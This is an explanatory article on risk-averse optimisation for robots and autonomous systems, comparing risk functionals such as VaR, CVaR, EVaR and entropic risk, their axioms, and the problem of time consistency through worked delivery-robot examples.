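# Risk-averse optimisation for autonomous systems: its use in safety-critical control and its unresolved problems

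## What does it mean for a machine to optimise against risk?

Risk-averse optimisation is a way of choosing a machine's actions when their consequences are uncertain. More common methods choose the actions with the best average outcome, or guard against the worst possible outcome. A risk-averse method focuses on the bad outcomes and accounts for both how likely they are and how bad they would be. Researchers have tried it on mobile robots, vehicles, stormwater networks and heating controls. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where investors have long had to decide how much average return to give up for protection against large losses.

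### A robot, a pedestrian and a range of costs

A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement as a pedestrian walks towards it. The robot can keep its speed and pass close by, or it can slow down and give way. Either way, the outcome is uncertain, because the pedestrian may walk straight on, drift across or stop. Engineers commonly model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each moment the situation has a state, here the positions and speeds of the robot and pedestrian. The robot takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action, not on what happened earlier. The designer may or may not know these probabilities.

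Every step adds a cost, which is small for a second of delay, larger for an uncomfortably close pass, and very large for a collision. Z is the total cost over the trip. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action for each situation. Because the pedestrian's movements are partly random, the same policy can lead to many values of Z. These values and their probabilities form the policy's cost distribution. A policy of giving way more often makes collisions less likely and delays more likely.

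An algorithm cannot easily rank whole distributions, so it needs one number for each. A risk functional (also "risk measure" or "risk metric") is a rule, written ρ, that turns a cost distribution into such a number. The designer then looks for the policy with the smallest ρ(Z), or the one with the smallest average cost among those that keep ρ(Z) under a limit. The average and the maximum are both risk functionals. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that anyone who assigns costs to outcomes has to pick a functional, and that roboticists had given the choice very little thought.

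### Averages, worst cases and the ground between

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) surveys about fifty years of work and sorts the field into three overlapping paradigms: risk-neutral, worst-case and risk-averse.

Risk-neutral optimisation evaluates a policy by its average cost. This is standard in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error. But very different cost distributions can have the same average, as Chapman (2022) stressed in *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*. A robot that incurs a cost of 2 on every trip has the same mean as one that incurs 1 on ninety-nine trips and 101 on the hundredth. If 101 represents hitting somebody, few people would call the two robots equally good. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar point by asking whether anyone would enjoy riding in a self-driving car after being told that its average behaviour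 is not to crash.

One way to account for collisions while still minimising average cost is to increase the penalty for a collision until the average reflects its seriousness. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that carelessly chosen penalties can make a robot behave irrationally. The approach still has some merit, because entropic risk, one of the oldest risk functionals, is essentially an average of transformed costs.

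In the worst-case paradigm, the designer sets bounds on what the surroundings might do and plans as if an opponent will choose the most damaging possibility within them. Wang and Chapman consider this suitable when the designer knows the bounds with enough certainty, the bounds do not change in unforeseen ways, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Aerospace engineers have had great success with the method, but it is less suitable for a robot on a pavement. A pedestrian within arm's reach could always step in front of the robot, so if the bounds include that step, the only policy with no possible collision may be to stay parked. Majumdar and Pavone similarly write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". The bounds are also hard to set because many common models of noise, including the bell curve, are unbounded.

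Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, describe the same dilemma for a rescue robot in a collapsed building. The robot may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average outcome may lead it to take a route that ends the mission.

The risk-averse paradigm lies between these two approaches. Wang and Chapman define it as a preference for cost distributions with particular features that reflect a wish to reduce harm. They deliberately leave the choice of features open, and it depends on the application.

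The practical benefit of this middle ground varies. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, studied robots that move among obstacles and can fail before they touch anything, because a speed that is safe now can commit them to a gap that is about to close. Their planner samples possible futures for the obstacles and scores each candidate speed by its average progress minus a penalty on the most dangerous fraction of those futures. It had no collisions in 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks, while a version that penalised the average danger had one. When Han and Zhu kept the penalty on the most dangerous futures but removed a simple safety filter that checks each command before execution, the robot collided in 28 of the 60 runs. In that setting, the filter did the most to prevent collisions, and focusing on the most dangerous futures helped slightly.

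### The main risk functionals

Suppose the delivery robot can either pass the pedestrian at full speed ("fast") or give way ("slow"), with invented costs. Fast has a cost of 1 with probability 0.95, 5 with probability 0.04 (the pedestrian has to jump aside) and 100 with probability 0.01 (a collision). Slow has a cost of 3 with probability 0.95 and 6 with probability 0.05. The mean cost is 2.15 for fast and 3.15 for slow, so a risk-neutral robot goes fast. The worst-case costs are 100 and 6, so a robot that minimises the worst-case cost gives way.

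**Value-at-risk (VaR)** is the cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

A smaller α means more caution. (Some authors write 1 − α for the same level, and some use rewards instead of costs, so a "95% VaR" in one paper can be a 5% VaR in another.) At α = 0.02, the VaR of fast is 5, because the cost stays at or below 5 with probability 0.99. The VaR of slow is 6. Fast therefore has the lower VaR, and the collision does not affect the comparison.

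A **chance constraint** limits the probability of a harmful event, for example by requiring that Z exceed 10 with probability at most 0.02. This is equivalent to a ceiling on VaR, and both options meet the constraint in this example. Majumdar and Pavone find chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as touching an obstacle, but unsuitable where severity matters, because costs beyond the threshold can grow without limit while the probability stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether a chance constraint is risk-averse. Wang and Chapman classify it as risk-neutral because a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which deals with MDPs whose state the machine sees only in part, counts it among the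 risk-averse approaches. Wang and Chapman are right about the arithmetic, although a designer who sets a very low probability limit is plainly trying to be cautious.

**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)** is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. For fast at α = 0.02, the worst 2% consists of the 1% of collisions at 100 and another 1% of near misses at 5, so the CVaR is 52.5. For slow it is 6. The usual formal definition is an optimisation problem:

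CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α }

Here E is the average and s is a trial threshold. Raising s by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second by P(Z > s)/α times that amount, because every outcome above s now exceeds it by less. The two effects balance when the probability of exceeding s is α, which makes s the VaR. For fast, with s = 5, the average excess is 0.01 × 95 = 0.95. Dividing by α = 0.02 gives 47.5, and adding s gives 52.5 again.

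Many texts explain CVaR more simply as the average cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. Wang and Chapman add the condition that the distribution must have no lump of probability exactly at the VaR. Fast has a 4% probability of a cost of 5, which is its VaR, so the simpler definition gives 24 instead of the correct 52.5. This error can easily arise in simulations with a few discrete outcomes.

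**Mean-variance** adds a multiple of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to the mean. It is easy to understand but penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. Wang and Chapman note that for a flood barrier, water far below the average level is no problem, yet it raises the variance as much as water equally far above it.

**Entropic risk**, or exponential utility, takes a number λ > 0 and computes

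(1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)]

The exponential magnifies large costs far more than small ones. E averages the magnified costs, and the logarithm and the division by λ convert that average back into units of cost. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the mean cost. For small λ, it is close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) derives this relation from a series expansion, for rewards rather than costs.

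That approximation explains why many engineers treat λ as a weight on variance, but it can be very inaccurate when costs have a long tail. For the fast option at λ = 0.01, it gives 2.64, while the true entropic risk is 2.84. At λ = 0.1, it gives 7.02, while the true value is 54.0. Wang and Chapman had seen no paper that formally measures this error for an autonomous system.

**Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR)** combines the exponential with a level α. It starts from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on rare events: the probability that Z reaches z is at most E[exp(λZ)] / exp(λz), for any λ > 0. Set this bound equal to α, solve for z, and keep the λ that gives the smallest answer:

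EVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over λ > 0 of { (1/λ) ln( E[exp(λZ)] / α ) }

The expression in braces is entropic risk plus ln(1/α)/λ, and the tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds EVaR from entropic risk in the same way, again for rewards. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), which introduced EVaR, presents it as the tightest upper bound on both VaR and CVaR obtainable from the Chernoff inequality. It also reports a broad class of problems that can be solved efficiently with EVaR but not with CVaR. EVaR's drawback is that it is more cautious than CVaR. For any α, mean ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR ≤ worst case, and *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses this ordering as a scale of conservatism. For fast at α = 0.02, the EVaR is about 91.4, close to the collision cost.

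All of these can evaluate the total cost once, from the start of the trip, which makes them static. A nested risk functional evaluates risk again at every step. For costs Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ over three steps, it has the form ν₀(Z₀ + ν₁(Z₁ + ν₂(Z₂))), where each ν is a one-step functional, such as a CVaR, that depends on what has happened by then. Unlike nested averages, which equal the overall average, nested CVaRs do not in general equal the CVaR of the total cost.

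### The choice of functional changes the action

| Functional | Fast | Slow | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.15 | 3.15 | Fast |
| Mean + 0.05 × variance | 7.02 | 3.17 | Slow |
| VaR, α = 0.02 | 5 | 6 | Fast |
| CVaR, α = 0.02 | 52.5 | 6 | Slow |
| EVaR, α = 0.02 | 91.4 | 6 | Slow |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.15 | Fast |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 54.0 | 3.17 | Slow |
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | Slow |

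The robot, the pedestrian and the probabilities are the same in every row, so whether the robot gives way depends on the functional and its parameter. Under CVaR, it gives way once α falls below one half. Under entropic risk, the change comes near λ = 0.013, a value that would mean little to most people choosing it in advance. Under VaR, the robot keeps going fast until α drops below 0.01, the probability of the collision.

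The penalty for a collision also affects some functionals but not others. If the designer set it at 1,000 instead of 100, the mean of fast would rise to 11.15 and even the risk-neutral robot would wait, but the VaR at α = 0.02 would still be 5.

### From exponential costs to robots

Economists had studied aversion to risk long before engineers did, and Harry Markowitz proposed trading mean against variance in investment portfolios in 1952. In control, the work began with Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which showed how to optimise an exponential criterion in an MDP. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) solved the corresponding problem for linear systems. Unlike the classical risk-neutral controller, the optimal controller for this problem depends on the size of the random disturbances, and it coincides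 with the solution of a two-player game. Exponential criteria dominated the field for the next three decades. In finance, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues' *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999) set out four properties that a sensible risk functional should have and called functionals with all four coherent; CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) showed how to minimise CVaR and find the VaR in the same calculation, often by linear programming. By 2014, Majumdar and Pavone report, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. Control theorists were working on the CVaR of an MDP's total cost by 2011, and Majumdar and Pavone applied the finance axioms to robots in 2017. By the time of Akella and colleagues' survey, roboticists were using VaR, CVaR and EVaR to plan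 routes, control motion and test finished controllers.

Three problems remain unresolved: how to compute risk-averse policies for large systems, which functional suits which kind of harm, and how to explain the chosen criterion and check that a machine meets it.

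## What rules should a way of measuring risk obey?

Whether the delivery robot gives way to the pedestrian depends on the risk functional, so a designer needs a reason to choose one functional over another. In finance, that reason comes from axioms, the properties a sensible functional should have. Majumdar and Pavone proposed six axioms for robots and argued that a robot whose functional violates them can behave unreasonably and even unsafely.

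### Six axioms and a deposit

Majumdar and Pavone base their argument on a fictional Robot Certification Agency. Before an owner may deploy a robot, the agency demands a deposit that it considers large enough to cover the robot's possible costs, such as repairs after a crash. The size of the deposit is ρ(Z). A risk-neutral agency asks for the average cost, and an extremely cautious one asks for the highest possible cost. This requires every cost to be an amount of money, which they assume from the start. Control engineers often use more abstract costs, such as the squared distance from a planned path, and it is hard to say what deposit would cover those.

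The six axioms are:

- *Monotonicity.* If Z is no larger than Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain should not need the larger deposit.
- *Translation invariance.* For a fixed amount c, ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. If the owner also has to pay a certain fee of 50, the deposit rises by 50.
- *Positive homogeneity.* For any β ≥ 0, ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z). Majumdar and Pavone compare this to a change of currency.
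- *Subadditivity.* ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
- *Comonotone additivity.* If Z and Z′ always rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots that fail in the same conditions cannot compensate for each other, so the owner gets no discount.
- *Law invariance.* If Z and Z′ have the same cost distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). A robot that costs 1 on heads and 10 on tails needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 on heads and 1 on tails.

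A functional is coherent if it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Comonotone additivity and law invariance narrow the choice further.

### Where mean-variance and VaR fail

Mean-variance breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone imagine four equally likely disturbances and two controllers. Controller A has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and controller B has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. B's cost is never lower than A's, so B should not be preferred. But if the score is the mean plus the variance, A scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and B scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. The robot picks B because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean. Wang and Chapman give a starker example, with a weight of 4 on the variance. A cost spread evenly between −1 and 1 scores about 1.33, so the robot would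 choose a certain cost of 1.2 over one that can never exceed 1.

Majumdar and Pavone test VaR on two gambles. The first costs 1 or 2 with probability 0.4 each and 3 with probability 0.2. The second costs 1 or 1.99 with probability 0.4 each and 10¹⁰ with probability 0.2. At α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first gamble and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to reduce its VaR by 0.01. The CVaR at the same level is about 2.67 for the first gamble and 6.7 billion for the second.

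VaR violates the axiom of subadditivity. Suppose that each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of an accident costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each robot is 0. But the chance of at least one accident is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An agency that used VaR would require nothing from two owners with one robot each, but 100 from one owner with both. CVaR is 80 for each robot and 103.2 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

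| Functional | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive | Comonotone additive | Law-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean-upper-semideviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
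| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Mean-upper-semideviation is the mean cost plus a multiple, at most 1, of the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean. Most of the entries come from a table by Majumdar and Pavone. They list mean-variance as only law invariant, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a fixed amount to every cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. They do not list EVaR.

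### Coherence as doubt about the probabilities

A coherent functional can also be described in terms of probabilities. A representation theorem, which both Majumdar and Pavone and Akella and colleagues present, puts every coherent functional in the form

ρ(Z) = the maximum over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z]

Here 𝒫 is a convex set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and E_p is the average cost if p is the true distribution. The designer plans for the distribution in 𝒫 with the highest average cost. If 𝒫 contains only the designer's own model, the result is the mean. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the result is the worst case.

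For CVaR, 𝒫 contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the model does. At α = 0.02, the limit is a factor of 50. The delivery robot's fast option has a 1% chance of a collision costing 100 and a 4% chance of a near miss costing 5. The worst distribution in 𝒫 raises the chance of a collision to 50% and gives the other 50% to the near miss. The average is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5, the same CVaR as before. A designer can therefore read α = 0.02 either as the fraction of worst cases that count or as an allowance that the model may understate the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 50.

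The formula also explains subadditivity. A designer must evaluate Z + Z′ under a single distribution, but can use a different worst distribution for each cost when evaluating them separately, so the separate risks add up to at least the risk of Z + Z′. For EVaR, the ambiguity set contains the distributions within a fixed relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of the model. Two costs that rise and fall together can have different worst distributions in that set. The risk of their sum is then strictly less than the sum of their risks, so EVaR is not comonotone additive.

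Functionals that satisfy all six axioms have an even simpler form, a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α. Researchers call them distortion risk metrics or spectral risk measures. For example, a designer could put 90% of the weight on the mean, which is CVaR at α = 1, and 10% on CVaR at α = 0.02. The fast option then scores 7.19 and the slow one 3.44, so the robot gives way. It gives way whenever the weight on the 2% tail exceeds about 2.1%. These functionals also rule out the ten-billion gamble. Since no CVaR is below the mean, they all score that gamble at two billion or more, and the harmless one at 3 or less.

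Without comonotone additivity, every coherent, law-invariant functional is the largest value in some set of these CVaR mixtures, under a technical condition on the probability model (Shapiro and Li, 2026, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*). EVaR is one such functional. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the narrower class that meets all six axioms, and *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) adopts it for planning and control, citing roboticists' arguments for it.

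### Objections to the axioms

The assumption that every cost is money is open to dispute. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids it by measuring different harms separately. Each rule for a self-driving car, such as avoiding collisions or signalling correctly, has its own measure of violation, its own risk functional and its own threshold. The car compares the amounts by which each trajectory exceeds the thresholds. A trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. Some rules, such as protecting property and protecting animals, may have no order of priority between them. Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons never form a cycle, and the proof assumes only monotonicity. The scheme therefore admits VaR but not mean-variance. It cannot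 produce a deposit, since it never adds harms together, but comparing trajectories does not require one.

Subadditivity makes most sense for high-level decisions, where a designer can spread risks across robots or tasks. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it suits low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning away from vertical and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot perform these two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. They leave open whether such controllers need other axioms. There is still a practical reason to keep subadditivity here. If one engineer limits the risk from leaning to 3 and another limits the risk from looking away to 2, subadditivity guarantees that the combined risk is at most 5. With VaR, the combined risk can exceed 5 even when both engineers meet their limits.

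In finance, the main complaint is about positive homogeneity. *Liquidity, risk measures, and concentration of measure* (2015) points out that doubling a loss then exactly doubles its risk, which ignores the difficulty of selling a large holding. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the same reason for the work of the mathematicians Föllmer and Schied, who relaxed the axioms. In place of homogeneity and subadditivity they required only convexity:

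ρ(tZ + (1 − t)Z′) ≤ tρ(Z) + (1 − t)ρ(Z′), for t between 0 and 1

Spreading the risk still does no harm, and may help. But if Z′ is a zero cost with zero risk, the inequality becomes ρ(tZ) ≤ tρ(Z), so halving a cost at least halves the risk, and doubling a cost at least doubles the risk.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because doubling a cost does not always double its risk. In an example by Wang and Chapman, doubling a cost that is either 1 or 2 gives an entropic risk of 3.81, whereas twice the original risk is 3.73. The gap can be much larger for rare and severe harm. With λ = 0.01, a 1% chance of losing 100 has an entropic risk of 1.70, while a 1% chance of losing 200 has a risk of 6.19, about 3.6 times as much.

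Majumdar and Pavone's comparison with a change of currency does not settle the matter, because λ also depends on the currency. If a designer switches from euros to cents and divides λ by 100, the entropic risk is exactly 100 times what it was. The disagreement is about whether two injuries are more than twice as bad as one, and where a designer should record that judgement. A designer can give the outcome with two injuries a higher cost and keep the functional homogeneous. That seems clearer for a single robot, since a convex functional magnifies long delays and fuel bills along with injuries. It works less well for a fleet, where the worst harm may come from many robots failing at once, which no single robot's cost function includes.

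In *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) relax the rules further. In place of subadditivity, they require only that scaling up a cost multiplies its risk by at least the same factor. This class includes VaR and every convex functional, and they consider it broad enough for all the risk measures used in practice. But mean-variance, which is common in robotics, falls outside the class because it is not monotone.

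Coherence also has a statistical drawback. Suppose that a tiny fraction ε of the probability moves to an outcome with cost κ. Shapiro and Li show that a law-invariant coherent functional then has a value of at least (1 − ε) times its old value plus εκ, which grows without bound as κ increases. VaR barely moves as long as ε is below α. If a fault in the delivery robot's records gave the fast option a 0.1% chance of a cost of one million, its CVaR at α = 0.02 would jump from 52.5 to about 50,052, while its VaR would stay at 5. VaR's insensitivity is an advantage if the million is a recording error, but a grave fault if it is a real possibility. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some researchers prefer CVaR because it responds to large losses. For a robot near people, checking the suspicious record is usually safer than using a functional that ignores it.

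### When today's assessment contradicts tomorrow's

All six axioms concern a single assessment. A robot keeps observing its surroundings as it moves, so it can reassess the remaining risk at every step, and these assessments may conflict.

Consistency over time is one such rule, and CVaR applied to the total cost can break it. In one example, a task has two equally likely branches, and a robot accepts the task if its CVaR with α = 2/3 is at most 0. In the uncertain branch, the final cost is 10, −10 or −10, each equally likely (a negative cost is a gain). The worst two thirds of cases are the 10 and one of the −10s, so the CVaR is 0. In the quiet branch, the final cost is certain to be 0, so the CVaR is also 0. The robot will therefore accept the task after the first step, whichever branch it enters. At the start, however, the possible costs are 10 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability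 1/2 and −10 with probability 1/3. The worst two thirds are the 10 and all the zeros, so the CVaR is (1/6 × 10) / (2/3) = 2.5 and the robot rejects the task. Majumdar and Pavone use a decision tree with the same conflict to argue against applying CVaR to the total cost.

The conflict can also run the other way. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, consider a process that moves up or down twice and costs 100 if it moves once in each direction. The probability of moving up is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the risk is the higher of the two average costs. This risk is 48 at the start but 60 after the first move, whichever way the process went. A decision-maker offered a certain cost of 50 instead would choose the process at the start, but would always prefer the certain cost after the first move.

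A functional is time-consistent if a cost that is at least as risky as another in every situation tomorrow is also at least as risky today. This definition concerns assessments. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) distinguishes it from a definition that concerns decisions, which requires the best plan at the start to remain the best later.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show how a decision-maker who uses CVaR can abandon their own plan partway through. Their example uses rewards, but it works the same way with costs. With probability 0.9, the decision-maker finishes immediately with a cost of −2. Otherwise they reach a middle state, where they can accept a certain cost of 0 or gamble on a cost of 2 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.1, CVaR at the start is −0.7 for the plan to gamble and 0 for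 the plan to play safe, so they plan to gamble. If they reach the middle state and compute CVaR again, the gamble has a CVaR of 2, so they play safe instead. The gamble's CVaR changes because the middle state makes up the whole of the worst 10% of outcomes at the start, so CVaR averages over everything that can happen there, whereas CVaR computed in the middle state covers only the worst 10% of what remains.

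One solution is to commit to the assessment made at the start. In this example, the decision-maker would raise α from 0.1 to 1 on reaching the middle state and then gamble as planned. This approach minimises the static risk itself, but it usually requires state augmentation, because the right action depends on the history as well as the current state.

### Nested risk and its price

The alternative is to build consistency into the functional. A nested risk functional does this by working backwards from the last step and treating the risk assessed at each step as a cost in the step before. In the task with two branches, nested CVaR at α = 2/3 is 0 in each branch, so it is also 0 at the start. The robot accepts the task at the start and still accepts it later. Iancu and colleagues also state the converse, a standard theorem that every time-consistent functional is a nest of one-step functionals.

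The guarantee is slightly weaker for decisions. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* reports that an optimal plan for a nested functional stays optimal if it is the only optimal plan, or if the functional responds to every reduction in cost. CVaR ignores reductions outside the worst cases, so a robot's plan can have the lowest possible nested CVaR and still waste time or fuel in the favourable branches. A designer can avoid this by re-optimising the action in every situation, including those that do not affect the nested CVaR.

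The larger problem is that caution can compound from step to step. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs only if three independent safeguards fail in a row, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The probability of the loss is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000, and static CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.000125 / 0.05 = 0.0025. Nested CVaR at the same level works backwards from the last safeguard. If the first two have failed, the worst 5% of cases are those in which the last fails too, so the CVaR is 1. One step earlier, there is a 5% chance of reaching a situation with a risk of 1, so the CVaR is again 1. This also holds at the first safeguard, so nested CVaR is 1, as it would be if the loss were certain.

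The difference comes from the ambiguity sets. Static CVaR at 5% allows the probability of the harm to be up to 20 times the model's estimate. Nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 20 at each step, or 8,000 over three steps. The result is also sensitive to the exact probabilities. If each safeguard failed 4% of the time, nested CVaR would be 0.8³ = 0.512.

This can make a machine give up too easily. In a longer version of their example, Gagne and Dayan add a chain of unlikely events that ends in a loss of 5. The decision-maker reaches the middle state one time in ten, and even from there the loss has a probability of only 0.001. With nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the decision-maker accepts a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid it. Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid with a goal on the right (a reward of 3), an exit on the left (a penalty of 2) and a pit below (a penalty of 15).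 The agent was twice as likely to slip downwards when moving towards the goal as when moving towards the exit. At α = 0.18, the agent that committed to its initial assessment headed for the goal from every square. The agent that used nested CVaR left by the exit straight away. An agent that recomputed ordinary CVaR at every square set off for the goal but turned back once it had slipped. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) attributes this kind of inconsistency to the tail being made up of different outcomes at each stage.

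But nesting does not always add caution. In the task with two branches, nested CVaR is 0 and static CVaR is 2.5. Iancu and colleagues show that neither is always higher than the other, but that some combinations give reliable bounds. Using CVaR in only one step of the nest and ordinary averages in the others gives a value no higher than static CVaR. Using CVaR in the first step and the worst case in every later step gives a value no lower than static CVaR. In the task with two branches, the worst final costs are 10 and 0, and their CVaR is 7.5, which is above 2.5. Using CVaR in the final step and the worst case before it gives 0, which is below 2.5 and so is not an upper bound.

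### Why no functional has every property

Ideally, a functional would depend only on the distribution of the total cost, like static CVaR, and would also be time-consistent, like nested CVaR. Very few functionals have both properties. Kupper and Schachermayer proved, for an infinite sequence of steps, that such a functional must be entropic if it also gives every possible harm a positive risk. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that two steps are enough. λ must also stay constant, the condition under which *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic risk is time-consistent.

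Entropic risk gives the same result whether it is calculated in stages or all at once, because the logarithm at the end of one assessment cancels the exponential at the beginning of the next, leaving a single average over all outcomes. In the two-branch task with λ = 0.1, the entropic risk is 1.41 in the uncertain branch and 0 in the quiet one. Taking the entropic risk of those two values gives 0.73, and so does a direct calculation from the distribution of final costs.

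Positive homogeneity then excludes entropic risk as well, except at its two extremes, the mean as λ approaches zero and the worst case as λ grows without limit. Shapiro and Li likewise report that the mean and the maximum are the only law-invariant coherent functionals that can be split into one-step functionals of the same kind. A time-consistent functional between those extremes must therefore lack either homogeneity or law invariance of the total cost.

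Nested CVaR is not law invariant. Suppose a single random event at the end of the task, with probability 0.000125, causes the same harm as the three failing safeguards. The total cost has the same distribution, but nested CVaR at 5% is 0.0025 instead of 1. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that such differences are legitimate, because a risk that becomes apparent early differs from one that stays hidden until the end. They propose a weaker axiom, adapted law invariance, which requires two costs to have equal risk only if information about them also emerges in the same way over time. Coherent functionals that satisfy this axiom measure risk at each step by a mixture of CVaRs, or by the largest value in a set of such mixtures.

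Their argument is convincing for an investor or a robot that can act on early information, but less so when the time steps only reflect how the software was written. If an engineer makes a controller update ten times a second instead of once and doesn't adjust α, its nested CVaR may change even though the danger to anyone nearby stays the same.

### Who defends static risk, and who defends nested risk

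Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested risk for robots that make a sequence of decisions, with a functional that meets all six axioms at each step. They accept that the overall number is hard to interpret and ask whether that is avoidable. Under nested risk, law invariance holds for each step but not for the total cost, so their agency could demand different deposits for two tasks with the same cost distribution. Akella and colleagues also favour nested coherent functionals, arguing that a single assessment captures the risks at only one moment, while those facing a robot on unfamiliar ground keep changing. Nested functionals are also easier to optimise one step at a time.

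Practitioners more often use static risk, according to Iancu and colleagues. A designer need only specify one functional and can calibrate it more easily from data. Banks, for instance, routinely compute a ten-day VaR at α = 0.01. Managers also told Iancu and colleagues they worried that repeated assessments would compound into excessive caution, and the example of the three safeguards supports that concern.

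Majumdar and Pavone also argue against static risk on the grounds that a robot's decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. An agent that commits to its initial CVaR violates this rule. In Gagne and Dayan's grid, it keeps heading for the goal along the edge of the pit, although an agent that started on the same square with the same α would turn back. It takes the larger risk because its initial assessment already counted those squares among the bad cases. That may be acceptable for a probe operating alone, where the operator cares about the result of the whole mission. It is much harder to justify to a pedestrian, who would be in more danger because of something that happened earlier in the robot's trip.

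Whether a policy is inconsistent, however, depends on which criterion the robot applies later. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, a designer can take almost any policy that no other policy beats in every respect and construct later criteria that make it time-consistent. Consistency alone therefore rules out very few policies. It is a reason to prefer a policy only if the designer can also defend the criteria the robot will use halfway through the task, whether those are a nested CVaR that treats a one-in-8,000 harm as certain or a static CVaR that relaxes α after bad luck.

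## How is a risk-averse policy computed, and why does the effort grow so fast?

After choosing a risk functional, a designer must find the policy that minimises it. Checking every policy is infeasible. A robot that chooses between two actions 48 times has about 280 trillion possible fixed schedules, and far more policies that react to events along the way. For some functionals, dynamic programming avoids this search. For static CVaR, it works only if the designer adds a memory to the model, which requires much more computation.

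### Solving backwards from the last step

Dynamic programming starts at the end of the task. It finds the best last action for every state the system could be in by then, and records the resulting cost. With those costs in hand it finds the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Let J_t(x) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards when the state is x. At the end, J_N(x) is simply the final cost, c_N(x). For earlier steps,

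J_t(x) = the minimum over actions u of { c_t(x, u) + E[J_{t+1}(next state)] }

where c_t(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x. The work is proportional to the number of steps times the number of states times the number of actions, so doubling the length of the task only doubles the work.

Suppose that the delivery robot's trip has two parts. The first stretch of pavement costs 0 if it is clear and 10 if there are roadworks, and the two are equally likely. The robot then reaches a crossing, where it can wait for the signal, which always costs 3, or go at once. Going costs 20 if a driver has to brake hard, which happens with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Its average cost is 2, so the risk-neutral robot goes, and the expected cost of the whole trip is 5 + 2 = 7. Whether roadworks delayed the robot does not affect its choice at the crossing, because the delay adds the same cost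 to both options.

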